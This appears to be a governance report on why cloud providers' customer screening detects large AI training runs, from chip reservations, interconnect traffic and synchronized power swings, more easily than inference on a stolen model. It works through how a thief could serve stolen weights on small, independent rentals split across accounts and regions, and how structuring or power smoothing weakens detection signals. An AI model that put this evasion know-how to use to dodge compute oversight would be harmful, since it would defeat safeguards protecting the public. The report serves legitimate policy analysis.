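# Why cloud customer screening detects large training runs more easily than distributed inference

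## What can a cloud provider know about its customers and their work?

Customer screening is the check that a cloud provider, a company that rents out AI chips, makes on its customers. The provider finds out who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the chips for, then watches for suspicious use throughout the rental. Banks have long done the same under the name "know your customer" (KYC). Since 2023, researchers and governments have worked on adapting the practice to AI, and most of their schemes are designed to detect customers who are training large new models. Someone who has stolen a finished model does not need to train one. Whether screening would detect that person too depends first on what the provider can see.

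### Chips, weights and theft

Large AI models run on specialized chips that are expensive to buy and house, so many developers rent them. The provider keeps the chips in data centers, supplies power, cooling and network connections, and lets customers use the machines remotely. The basic unit is the node, a single server that typically holds eight AI chips. A fast network, the interconnect, joins the chips inside a node and can join many nodes into a cluster. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), providers rent nodes on demand, by the second or the hour, or reserve them for days or months. The provider usually keeps a layer of its own software on the machine. On a "bare metal" server, the customer runs all the software, so the provider has more difficulty measuring what happens inside, though it still controls the network.

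An AI model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the computation that produces or changes these weights. During training, the model processes a very large body of data while software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the results. Inference, or serving, means running a finished model to answer requests, without changing its weights. Fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model using a smaller set of data, also counts as training because it changes the weights.

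Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of the day, is expensive. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, cite an estimate of $50 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and put the growth in training computation since 2010 at a factor of 55 million. Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who copies that file, knows enough about the model's structure to load it, and has suitable chips can use the model to answer requests without paying to train it again.

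Distillation is another way to copy a model. The copier sends the model many questions and uses the answers to train its own. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, three US security agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese firms of doing this across millions of exchanges. According to the agencies, distillation made training cheaper and faster for those firms, but they still had to train a model, which a thief who has the weights does not need to do.

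Intruders do get close to such files. Fireworks AI, which supplies AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that in the second breach, the attackers came in through an outside cloud provider, ran their own workload on Fireworks' development machines and gained access to data sets and other AI-related data. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a news summary published in Taiwan, reports that they also gained access to incomplete model weights. The incident falls short of the theft at issue here because an incomplete set of weights is not a working model.

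### Identity, resource use and content

What a provider may know about a customer comes in three kinds: identity, resource use and content. Heim and colleagues drew up an inventory of what providers already collect. They worked from the published privacy policies of six companies, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft and some much smaller firms, and from six interviews with commercial providers. Condensed and sorted into the three kinds, their findings are these:

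| Kind of knowledge | Examples | Does the provider hold it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Resource use, from billing | Type and number of chips, hours in use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Resource use, across the cluster | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes | Partly, at a likely cost in performance |
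| Resource use, inside the node | How busy the chips' cores and memory are | Some providers do | Partly, at a likely cost in performance |
| Content | Code, data, settings of the model | Normally no | Little need to |

Identity records can include government-issued documents, tax numbers, bank details, the places and time zones from which people log in, and the language set on their devices. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this, and mention websites that advertise AI-generated photographs of identity documents. The customer's stated purpose is even weaker evidence. A provider can ask for it, but Egan and Heim acknowledge that it is difficult to verify in practice, partly because training and inference can both use a lot of computing power.

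Heim and colleagues nevertheless consider identity checks feasible because few customers want enough chips to train a frontier model. A provider can therefore investigate each of them thoroughly, if necessary by commissioning an intelligence report on the owners, as banks do for risky clients. This argument does not extend to everyone who rents a node.

A cloud provider's most reliable knowledge about its customers is of their resource use. To bill them, it must know which chips each customer had and for how long. Providers also collect telemetry, which includes measurements such as power draw, memory use and network traffic. These show how hard a chip is working without showing the data it processes. Providers use telemetry to keep their clusters healthy and to improve their service. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees with Heim and colleagues that the data systems providers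 already run cover the core indicators a regulator would need.

From such records a provider can estimate the total computation a customer has used. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the sum:

computation used = peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilization × seconds in use × number of chips

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches. One node of eight chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, performs about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days at 40% utilization. If the provider has no measurements from the chips, it can assume a typical utilization and estimate the total from the bill.

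The result is the same whether the eight chips trained a small model, answered questions from the public or did each for half the month. Heim and colleagues therefore distinguish two tasks. Compute accounting gives the amount of computation the customer used, which is also the upper limit on the size of any single job the customer could have run. Workload classification is the attempt to infer from telemetry what kind of job it was. Accounting takes little more than arithmetic, but telemetry is indirect evidence, and how well classification works has to be tested by experiment.

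### What keeps the content closed

Content means the customer's code and data, the weights it loads and the prompts its users send. A provider could inspect the weights to determine directly whether a model was stolen, if it had something to compare them with. But providers normally do not look at content, and *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) finds no public sign that the leading providers inspect the models on their machines.

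Contracts are one limit on what a cloud provider can know about its customers' work. Amazon agrees not to access or use customer content without consent, except where the law or a binding order requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and says it builds no back doors for governments. Google's terms are somewhat more permissive, allowing the company to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

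Beyond these promises, technical barriers can stop a provider from reading customers' data even if it wants to. All three companies offer encryption of stored data, and customers can arrange to hold the keys themselves. A chip ordinarily has to work on decrypted data, however, which can expose the data to the provider while the computation runs. Customers can prevent this by turning on confidential computing, which runs the work in an isolated area of the hardware whose contents the provider cannot read.

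US constitutional law probably draws the line in about the same place. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Supreme Court declined to protect the numbers a telephone customer dials, because the telephone company records them for its own business. Lu reasons that chip orders and usage logs resemble dialed numbers, so the government can likely require providers to report them. Encrypted files are more like a locked container, and Lu expects them to be protected. Courts have not settled this, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption cannot by itself create a right to privacy. A provider acts as a private party when it investigates a customer to enforce its own terms of service, but if it opens customers' files because a statute requires it to, it may count as an agent of the government and face the same constitutional limits.

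European privacy law depends more on whom a record describes than on what type of record it is. The General Data Protection Regulation protects individuals and, as Heim and colleagues point out, typically puts fewer constraints on data about companies. This makes it easier to oversee a few corporate customers with huge orders, but helps less with small accounts that may belong to individuals.

Providers can still gain access to some customer content. Amazon's acceptable-use policy, for instance, bans illegal activity and allows the company to investigate suspected violations, and a court order can compel a provider to disclose whatever it is technically able to read. But both routes require a suspicion that came from another source, so in practice providers can use content to confirm a suspicion about a customer but seldom to form one.

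When the provider itself runs a model for the customer, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that an automated system could keep and inspect particular logs if strong signs of misuse appear. For customers who rent the hardware and run their own inference, the paper suggests that monitoring content might have to wait for advances in confidential computing. A thief who brings a stolen file of weights would most naturally belong to this group.

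### A scheme with training in mind

Egan and Heim modeled their scheme for screening AI customers on bank regulation. US law requires banks to identify their customers and the people who ultimately own them, examine risky clients more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim adopted most of these duties and also studied where they had failed. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston prompted them to. Customers also learned to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold by splitting larger sums into smaller transactions, which bankers call structuring. The cloud equivalent, compute structuring, is splitting one large computing job into parts that each stay below a reporting threshold.

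Others had proposed identity checks for cloud customers before Egan and Heim. A 2021 US executive order had told the Department of Commerce to make providers verify who was applying for accounts, as a measure against malicious cyber activity, and Microsoft had called for a KYC program for advanced AI earlier in 2023. Egan and Heim added a detailed scheme intended to provide "greater public oversight of frontier AI development" and to close a loophole in export controls that let Chinese organizations rent remote access to chips they were not allowed to buy.

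Egan and Heim suggested setting a threshold at the amount of computation used to train models such as GPT-4. Providers would count each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached it would have to pass the full identity check or lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because frontier developers used so much more computation than everyone else that most customers would either exceed the threshold from the outset or never come near it. The threshold would also keep the burden off small firms, which matters because US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

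The paper leaves out inference. A footnote puts computing power for large-scale deployment outside the paper's scope and mentions it as a possible tool for later. The monitoring recommended once a customer has passed the check also emphasizes training. The paper's example of use that departs from the stated purpose is a customer who declared deployment but whose usage pattern suggests training. A thief who declares an inference business and then runs inference produces no such mismatch.

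Focusing on large training runs was a sensible place to start in 2023, because someone has to train a dangerous model before anyone can misuse it, and very few customers could pay for the training. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, likewise asked providers to report foreign customers' large training runs. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

Heim and colleagues widened the idea in 2024, giving providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. They included large-scale inference among the things a provider could probably detect. They discuss the theft of weights mainly as a security problem that well-guarded data centers help prevent. They also mention catching the unauthorized deployment of models at scale, but judge that a provider cannot act against a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data.

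The focus on training continued after the first proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still describes customer screening as a way to control access to the computing power needed to train frontier systems. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a practical reason why this focus may be hard to change: providers screening for training deal with large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, whereas those screening for inference have to handle masses of small requests, many generated by software.

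Suppose one customer of a cloud provider is training a frontier model and another is serving a stolen one. Which of the three kinds of knowledge (identity, resource use or content) would let the provider detect each activity?

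## Why is a large training run hard to hide from the company renting out the chips?

A provider can detect the training of a frontier model from resource use alone. The job needs so much computation, and its parts depend on one another so closely during each training step, that the customer has to rent thousands of neighboring chips for weeks and run them in unison.

### One step of training

Training repeats a short cycle, the step, many thousands of times. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describe how it runs on a large cluster. The software puts a copy of the model on each chip, or spreads a copy over a small group of chips if the model is too big for one. Each copy receives its own share of a batch of training data. A step then has four parts:

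1. In the forward pass, each copy processes its data and produces predictions. For a language model, these are guesses at the next word.
2. In the backward pass, the software measures how far the predictions missed and calculates, for each weight, how a small change would affect the error. The results are the gradients, one number per weight.
3. The copies exchange their gradients. Each copy has processed different data and so has different gradients, which the chips must average across the whole cluster. Engineers call this operation all-reduce.
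4. Each copy updates its weights using the averaged gradients. All the copies are then identical again.

Every chip waits for the slowest one, because a copy that began its next step before the exchange had finished would be working with outdated weights. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect at Meta's 150-megawatt cluster of 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, where reducing the power of a single chip slows the entire job. When the cluster has to save power, Meta's engineers therefore prefer to take a little from every chip in the job. Developers can synchronize the chips less strictly, for instance to train over slow networks, but Choukse and colleagues note that letting chips work with outdated weights reduces accuracy and makes training converge less well.

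### The traffic between chips

The exchange moves a lot of data. Suppose p participants each hold gradients of total size M. If each sent all its gradients to every other participant, it would send (p − 1) × M per step, which for 1,000 participants is 999 times the size of its gradients.

Ring all-reduce is far cheaper. The participants form a circle and cut their gradients into p chunks. Each passes a chunk to its neighbor, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After p − 1 rounds, every participant holds one chunk containing the complete total. Another p − 1 rounds carry the finished chunks around the circle. Each participant has then sent 2(p − 1) chunks of size M/p:

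data sent per participant per step = 2 × (p − 1)/p × M

*The Life of a Token* (2026) gives this formula. Each participant sends 1.5 times M in a group of four and 1.998 times M in a group of 1,000, so the factor is practically two in a large cluster. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a way to save memory during training, gives the same factor of two for standard training.

If each gradient is stored in two bytes, the gradients of a model with 100 billion weights occupy 200 gigabytes, and each participant sends nearly 400 gigabytes per step. If 16 chips share one copy of the model, each chip sends about 25 gigabytes. In Meta's cluster, each chip has a connection of 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second to the others, so sending the data takes about a quarter of a second. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, it would take 200 seconds. Choukse and colleagues report that power dips with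 each round of communication, at intervals from about a second to tens of seconds, so a customer using the slow connection would be paying for chips that spent most of their time waiting.

Developers can hide part of the delay by sending some gradients while the backward pass is still running. According to Choukse and colleagues, most jobs still have a significant pause to synchronize at the end of each step.

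Large clusters have a separate network just for traffic between chips. Meta's network has three layers of switches and uses 8 to 9% of the site's power. A second network, at 200 gigabits per second per chip, handles all other traffic. To train a large model, a customer has to ask the provider for chips connected to the chip-to-chip network, and the provider owns that network's switches.

### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP

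President Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold for a training run at 10²⁶ operations. The H100, an Nvidia chip that many clusters still use, has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP per second, or 989 × 10¹² operations. At 40% utilization, the run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 70 million chip-hours.

To finish in 90 days (2,160 hours), the customer needs about 32,500 chips, or more than 4,000 nodes. Heim and colleagues estimate around 60,000 H100s for the same threshold and duration, assuming 34% utilization. The lower utilization explains only part of the gap, since using 34% at 989 teraFLOP per second would raise the first estimate to about 38,000. Under either estimate, the customer needs tens of thousands of chips.

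Each dollar of hourly rent per chip adds about $70 million to the bill. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $140 million. Using Meta's planning figures, Ardestani and colleagues calculate that a 150-megawatt site can hold about 108,000 H100s with their servers, network and supporting equipment, which is 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The 32,500 chips in the example would therefore need about 45 megawatts and use up to 97 million kilowatt-hours over 90 days.

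The same training run requires fewer chips if they are newer. Meta projects that a GB200 does 2.4 times as much training work as an H100. At that ratio, about 13,500 GB200s could finish the run in 90 days on roughly 24 megawatts, and Meta's whole cluster could finish it in about 15 days. For 2024, Heim and colleagues suggested filtering for customers with "tens of thousands of chips". A provider that used only that filter would now have to lower the number or count computation instead.

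The training run in the example above is large for a cloud customer but no longer extreme. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) lists MegaScale, a language model with 530 billion weights, at 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 12,288 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, drawing about 9.7 megawatts. The example involves 26 times as much computation. But by 2025, according to Choukse and colleagues, a single job could span more than 100,000 chips and fill most of a data center, or several data centers on the same power grid. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes communication software that Meta wrote for clusters of that size and tested on its Llama 4 model.

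### What the provider sees, and when

Six signals follow from the mechanism:

| Signal | Why training produces it | When the provider learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Very many chips | Tens of millions of chip-hours have to fit into a few months | Sales talks and contract |
| A long, unbroken reservation | Each step starts from the weights that the last step produced | Sales talks and contract |
| Neighboring chips on one fast network | All copies exchange gradients in every step | Sales talks and contract |
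| Steady traffic between chips | The exchange repeats with nearly the same volume of data | During the run |
| Power swings in unison | All chips calculate together, then wait together | During the run |
| Large, regular writes to storage | The customer saves the model in case hardware fails | During the run |

The signals in the contract are the most useful because the provider can question or refuse the customer before the run begins. They are also hard to avoid. A customer who ordered a tenth of the chips in the example would have to keep them for 900 days. The customer also can't run the steps at the same time in separate rentals, because each step depends on the one before.

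Orders of this size also take planning. Meta's engineers choose the chips and design the power and network for a new cluster 6 to 12 months before the chips become generally available. Ardestani and colleagues consider it impractical to move racks once they are in place, because workers would have to lay much of the fiber again. To supply 32,500 connected chips, a provider has to set aside a suitable block rather than combine whatever machines are free in different buildings, and it will want to know who is going to pay for that block.

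A customer can't easily avoid these signals by splitting a run across accounts, a tactic called compute structuring. If a customer spread the example run over ten accounts at one provider, each account would still hold 3,250 chips, and the chips would still have to exchange gradients across accounts. Heim and colleagues note that the provider's network records show which nodes can communicate and therefore might be working on the same job. Heavy, regular traffic between supposedly unrelated customers would stand out.

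A customer might train in stages, switching providers before reaching the threshold for total computation at any of them. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate the rate of computation as well as the total. Leaving a provider after three weeks instead of three months reduces the total computation there, but not the number of chips the customer rents at a time.

Once the run is under way, the cloud company can use telemetry to check what the customer said when signing the contract. Heim and colleagues expect frontier training to use the chips at a fairly constant level, with regular patterns of communication inside the cluster and little traffic to the internet. Most of the data needed for training is already in the cluster, whereas a model that serves the public has to receive requests and send back answers.

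Saving the model during training leaves a trace in the storage system. Each saved version, called a checkpoint, lets the run resume after a failure. For a model with 100 billion weights, the weights alone fill 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and developers often save other data about the state of the training. Encryption hides a checkpoint's contents from the provider, but the provider can still record its size and when the customer saved it.

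### Power in unison

Researchers have measured the synchronized power swings more than any other signal. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives an H100's rated power as 700 watts and its idle power as about 100 watts. Including losses in the power supply, demand on the grid falls by 667 watts when a chip drops from full load to idle. If 100,000 chips do this at once, demand falls by about 67 megawatts. For the 32,500 chips in the example, it falls by about 22 megawatts.

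Those are upper limits, because chips do not always fall to idle between steps. In *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (2024), Patel, Choukse and colleagues trained three smaller language models on a single server. At the end of a step, power fell to 75%, 50% or 20% of the chips' rated power, depending on the model. The speed of the drop varies less. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply to even out the swings, reports that an H100's power can drop by 80% within milliseconds.

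Lockstep matters more as the cluster grows. If 10,000 chips all raise or lower their power draw by the same amount at the same moment, the total changes by 10,000 times that amount. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel out. The typical change in the total then grows only with the square root of the number of chips, so it is about 100 times that of one chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) applies this square-root rule to independent copies of a model that answer requests. Each copy also works in steps, but its power draw has no fixed rhythm because requests keep joining and leaving the batch.

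Patel and colleagues checked this difference in production. They recorded the power of training and serving clusters at a large cloud provider, in the days of the A100:

| | Training | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, as share of available power | 97% | 79% |
| Largest rise within two seconds, as share of available power | 37.5% | 9% |
| Pattern | Coordinated swings every few seconds | Daily rhythm with small short-term changes |

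Individual serving machines also had high peaks, because power use jumps when a model reads a new prompt. But users send prompts at different times, so the peaks on different machines rarely coincided. The comparison is the most direct evidence available that the difference also appears outside the laboratory, but it comes from one provider, and the serving cluster ran an interactive service. A cluster that processed large batches of documents overnight might not follow the same daily pattern.

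Newer measurements support the reasoning about scale. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded the power draw of H100s every tenth of a second at the National Laboratory of the Rockies. They fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-weight language model, Llama 2, on 2, 4, 8 and 16 nodes with four chips each. The variation in power grew in proportion to the number of nodes, so it was about eight times as large on 16 nodes as on two. If each node's power had varied independently, it would have been less than three times as large. Some of the variation came from starting the job and pausing to test the model, so the gradient exchange does not account for all of it.

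The rhythm can even reach the public grid. Dominion, a power company in Virginia, found a regular swing at about 0.40 hertz, or one cycle every two and a half seconds, in a year of grid measurements. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that the swing came from computing work in data centers, though engineers first took it for a stability problem.

A training run spread over several sites still has a rhythm in its power use. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains that when one training job runs on several campuses, each with its own grid connection, the power at every campus follows the same steps. The paper describes a brief rise in power when the chips synchronize, but the readings from Choukse and colleagues and from Patel and colleagues show a fall. Either would give the sites a shared rhythm, though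 an observer would have to compare data from all of them to recognize it.

The power swings are probably the least durable of the six signals, because operators have good reasons to get rid of them. Large swings can damage generators, and utilities have begun to limit them. According to Cheerla, Southern Company, a US utility, limits a facility's regular power swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz, a range that includes the usual pace of training. Meta already runs software that fills the pauses with useless calculations. Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the swings from a large training cluster and slowed the training by less than 3%. *EasyRider* proposes equipment in the rack that would spread power changes that take milliseconds over 30 seconds or more.

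A provider may therefore see a smooth power curve from an honest training customer. Equipment in the rack smooths only the power drawn from the grid, so the provider could still measure the swings at the chips. Software like Meta's flattens the swings at the chips as well. Neither method changes the size of the reservation, the need for a fast network or the traffic over it.

### What the signals leave open

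A provider that recognizes a large training run still does not know what the customer is training, because it does not see the code or data. Biden's order, for example, had special reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A provider could not reliably tell such a model from one trained on ordinary text by looking at the chips, traffic and power use.

A large reservation does not prove that the customer is training a model. Meta can use its cluster for training or for serving, and scientists also rent large groups of connected chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modeling as work that a power meter alone cannot distinguish from AI training. Kimpson and colleagues, who tested their detector on simulated data, also note that it responds to a regular schedule, so any other job with a similar schedule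 will trigger it. This is one reason researchers have tried to build classifiers that combine several measurements. The uncertainty is a limited problem for very large orders, because few customers place them and the provider can question each one.

Customer screening has a bigger gap among the leading developers, many of which do not rent from an independent provider. Heim and colleagues observe that these companies often run their own data centers or partner closely with firms that do. Meta, for example, both owns and uses a cluster of 83,000 chips, so no outside company checks its identity or asks about its plans. Heim and colleagues argue that the same duties should apply to companies that supply their own computing power, but this would be self-reporting unless someone else checked the records.

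The signals also get weaker as training jobs get smaller. Vercellino and colleagues' fine-tuning job took an average of 86 minutes on two nodes with eight chips in total. That is about 11 chip-hours, compared with 70 million for the run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips exchanged gradients in every step, as they would in a frontier run, but a customer can rent two nodes without negotiating a contract or reserving part of a data center, and the nodes' power draw swings by a few kilowatts at most.

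## How much hardware does it take to run a stolen model?

Someone who has stolen a finished model does not need the tens of millions of chip-hours used to train it. They only need enough chips to hold the weights in memory, and a single node of recent chips can hold a model with 700 billion weights. More nodes let them answer more requests, but the nodes do not have to be near one another or communicate.

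### From prompt to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An English token averages about four characters. The model produces an answer in two phases:

1. In prefill, the chips process all the tokens of the prompt at once and store intermediate results for each one. This store, the key-value cache, is the working memory of the conversation.
2. In decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips use the weights and the cache, then add the new token's results to the cache.

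Prefill keeps a chip's calculating units busy because it applies each weight to many tokens. During decode, a conversation advances by only one token per step, so the chips spend most of their time reading weights and cache from memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore identifies memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read per second, as the limit on decode. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the same reasoning to estimate how fast the world's chips could generate text. Simplified, the sum for one decode step is:

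time per step ≈ (size of the weights + number of conversations × cache per conversation) ÷ memory bandwidth

Serving software handles many conversations together in a batch, so the chips read the weights only once per step for all of them. According to *InferenceX Articles*, a series by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, the eight Nvidia H200 chips in a node can together read 38.4 terabytes per second. They take about 18 milliseconds to read 700 gigabytes of weights, whether the batch holds one conversation or a hundred. Reading a hundred conversations' caches, at 0.28 gigabytes each, adds less than a millisecond in total. Actual systems are slower. Epoch AI's calculations best matched 111 test runs when they assumed that the chips achieved about 30% of their rated bandwidth.

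Because inference depends so heavily on memory, a chip can be poor at training and good at inference. IFP, a US think tank, says Nvidia's H20 is not particularly fast for training but is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and communication as well as FLOP per second.

### The smallest replica

A replica is one complete running copy of a model, on one machine or a small group of connected machines. Apart from some space for the serving software, its memory has to hold two things:

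memory needed = number of weights × bytes per weight + number of conversations × cache per conversation

Suppose the stolen model has 700 billion weights, slightly more than the 671 billion in DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model. At one byte per weight, the stolen model takes up 700 gigabytes. An H200 GPU has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a node of eight has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves up to 428 gigabytes for conversations.

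The number of conversations that fit depends on their length. Epoch AI puts the cache of Kimi K2.6, another openly available Chinese model, at about 280 megabytes for a prompt of 8,000 tokens. If the stolen model's cache were equally compact, the node could hold about 1,500 conversations of that length. At 128,000 tokens, a length Epoch AI uses to represent work by AI agents, each cache would take 4.5 gigabytes and fewer than 100 would fit. Many models have less compact caches.

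Nodes with too little memory to hold the model generate text much more slowly. The H100 calculates as fast as the H200 but has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them cannot hold the 700-gigabyte model. SemiAnalysis tested both chips with DeepSeek R1, which is the same size as DeepSeek-V3, while giving each user 50 tokens per second. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens per second per chip, and *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74. With no minimum speed per user, the highest rates were 2,965 for the H200 and 1,376 for the H100, so the H100 is much more competitive when users can wait.

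Newer nodes have more capacity. NVIDIA's *How to get best performance on DeepSeek-R1 in TensorRT-LLM* gives a maximum of more than 30,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1 on one node with eight Blackwell chips.

### Copies that need no contact

Copies of a model in training have to exchange gradients at every step, but replicas of a finished model don't need to exchange anything, because inference leaves the weights unchanged. A load balancer sends each request to one replica, which produces the whole answer.

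Researchers who model commercial services assume that copies of a model run independently. *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (2026) works out the power use of a single copy, then estimates the total for many copies from the requests each receives. *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) studies services spread over several regions. An operator can also add or remove copies while the rest keep working. According to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an English version of DeepSeek's own account, the company takes nodes out of service at night, when demand is low, and uses them for research and training.

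A long conversation runs most efficiently on the model replica that already holds its cache. If that replica is busy or has shut down, another can rebuild the cache by processing the text again.

Users' requests produce very little network traffic. At 50 tokens per second, a user receives about 200 bytes of text per second. If 288 H200s each processed 982 tokens per second, all their prompts and answers would total about 1.1 megabytes per second, roughly as much as two high-definition video streams. Formatting and encryption add to this, but the total is still tiny compared with training, where each copy of a model with 100 billion weights sends nearly 400 gigabytes at every step. The only large transfer is at the start, when each node receives the weights. Sending 700 gigabytes of weights over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes a little over nine minutes.

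### A stolen model on 288 chips

The rest of this report uses the following example. A thief has the model with 700 billion weights and rents 36 nodes of eight H200s each (288 chips) through twelve accounts in four regions. Each account has three nodes, or 24 chips, and each node runs its own copy of the model.

SemiAnalysis measured throughput with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, counting both. One ninth of the tokens are therefore output, the text that the model generates. Multiplying the measured rates by 288 chips and 86,400 seconds gives the daily total:

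| Test result used | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per day, 288 chips | Of which output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens per second for each user | 982 | 24 billion | 2.7 billion |
| 30 tokens per second for each user | 1,388 | 35 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Highest rate measured | 2,965 | 74 billion | 8.2 billion |

Even the lowest estimate, 2.7 billion output tokens, is about 2 billion words a day, the length of 20,000 long novels.

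An actual service might produce less, because SemiAnalysis kept the chips supplied with work, whereas demand from users varies. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino and colleagues expect a live service to draw less power on average than an offline benchmark but use more energy per token. Some of SemiAnalysis' tests also joined several nodes, which the thief in this example does not do.

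DeepSeek's published figures suggest that an efficient service could produce much more. Over 24 hours in February 2025, the company used an average of 226.75 nodes, about 1,800 chips, to serve its V3 and R1 models. The service handled 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). At the same rate per chip, 288 chips would generate about 27 billion output tokens a day, ten times the lowest estimate in the table.

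Much of the gap between DeepSeek and SemiAnalysis' tests comes from differences in workload. DeepSeek could reuse stored results for 56% of its input tokens, so its chips processed only about 1.6 new input tokens for each output token, compared with eight in SemiAnalysis' tests. Its users also received only 20 to 22 tokens per second. Better chips do not explain the gap, because DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Part of the gap comes from how DeepSeek connected its chips.

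The rental is cheap by the standards of AI development. SemiAnalysis lists H200s at $1.22 to $2.05 per hour, so the 288 chips cost between $8,400 and $14,200 a day. Over 90 days, the chips provide about 622,000 chip-hours, compared with 70 million for the 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Even if a provider knew that all twelve accounts belonged together and counted all their usage as training, the total would be less than 1% of that run.

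### Larger models

The most capable models may well have more than 700 billion weights. Their developers mostly do not disclose the size, and Epoch AI acknowledges that little is known about how they differ inside from open models such as Kimi K2.6. Among open models, DeepSeek V4, which SemiAnalysis tested in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 16T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*, has 1.6 trillion weights. The memory sum gives the smallest replica for several sizes:

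| Model | Bytes per weight | Size of the weights | H200 nodes per replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case, 700 billion weights | 1 | 0.7 TB | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4, 1.6 trillion | 1 | 1.6 TB | 2 |
| Hypothetical model, 5 trillion | 1 | 5 TB | 5 |
| Same model, stored more compactly | 0.5 | 2.5 TB | 3 |

Within a replica that spans several nodes, the chips must communicate for every token, so the thief needs nodes on the same fast network. In the reference case, no account has more than three nodes, which is too few to run the hypothetical model at one byte per weight. If the thief instead rented the 36 nodes in connected groups of five, they could run seven replicas. The replicas would still be independent of one another, but each rental would be larger and need a better network.

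A single large rack can replace such a group. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 chips with a total of 13.4 terabytes of memory, which would hold the hypothetical model and leave more than 8 terabytes for conversations. Its successor, the GB300, has 20.7 terabytes. Epoch AI estimates that one GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts could generate 400,000 output tokens per second, nearly 13 times the lowest estimate for all 288 H200s. This figure comes from a calculation adjusted to test data rather than a measurement. The hypothetical model, with 5 trillion weights, needs more memory than Kimi K2.6 and would probably run more slowly.

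A thief with a model of several trillion weights therefore has to rent about 40 connected H200s, or one rack, at a time. A provider may notice this order more easily than one for a single node, but it is still about a thousandth of the 32,500 H100s in the training example.

### The cost of spreading out

Operators of large services usually spread each replica across many nodes, even if the model fits on one, because this gets more work out of each chip. This is particularly true of mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's, which contain many sections called experts and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token.

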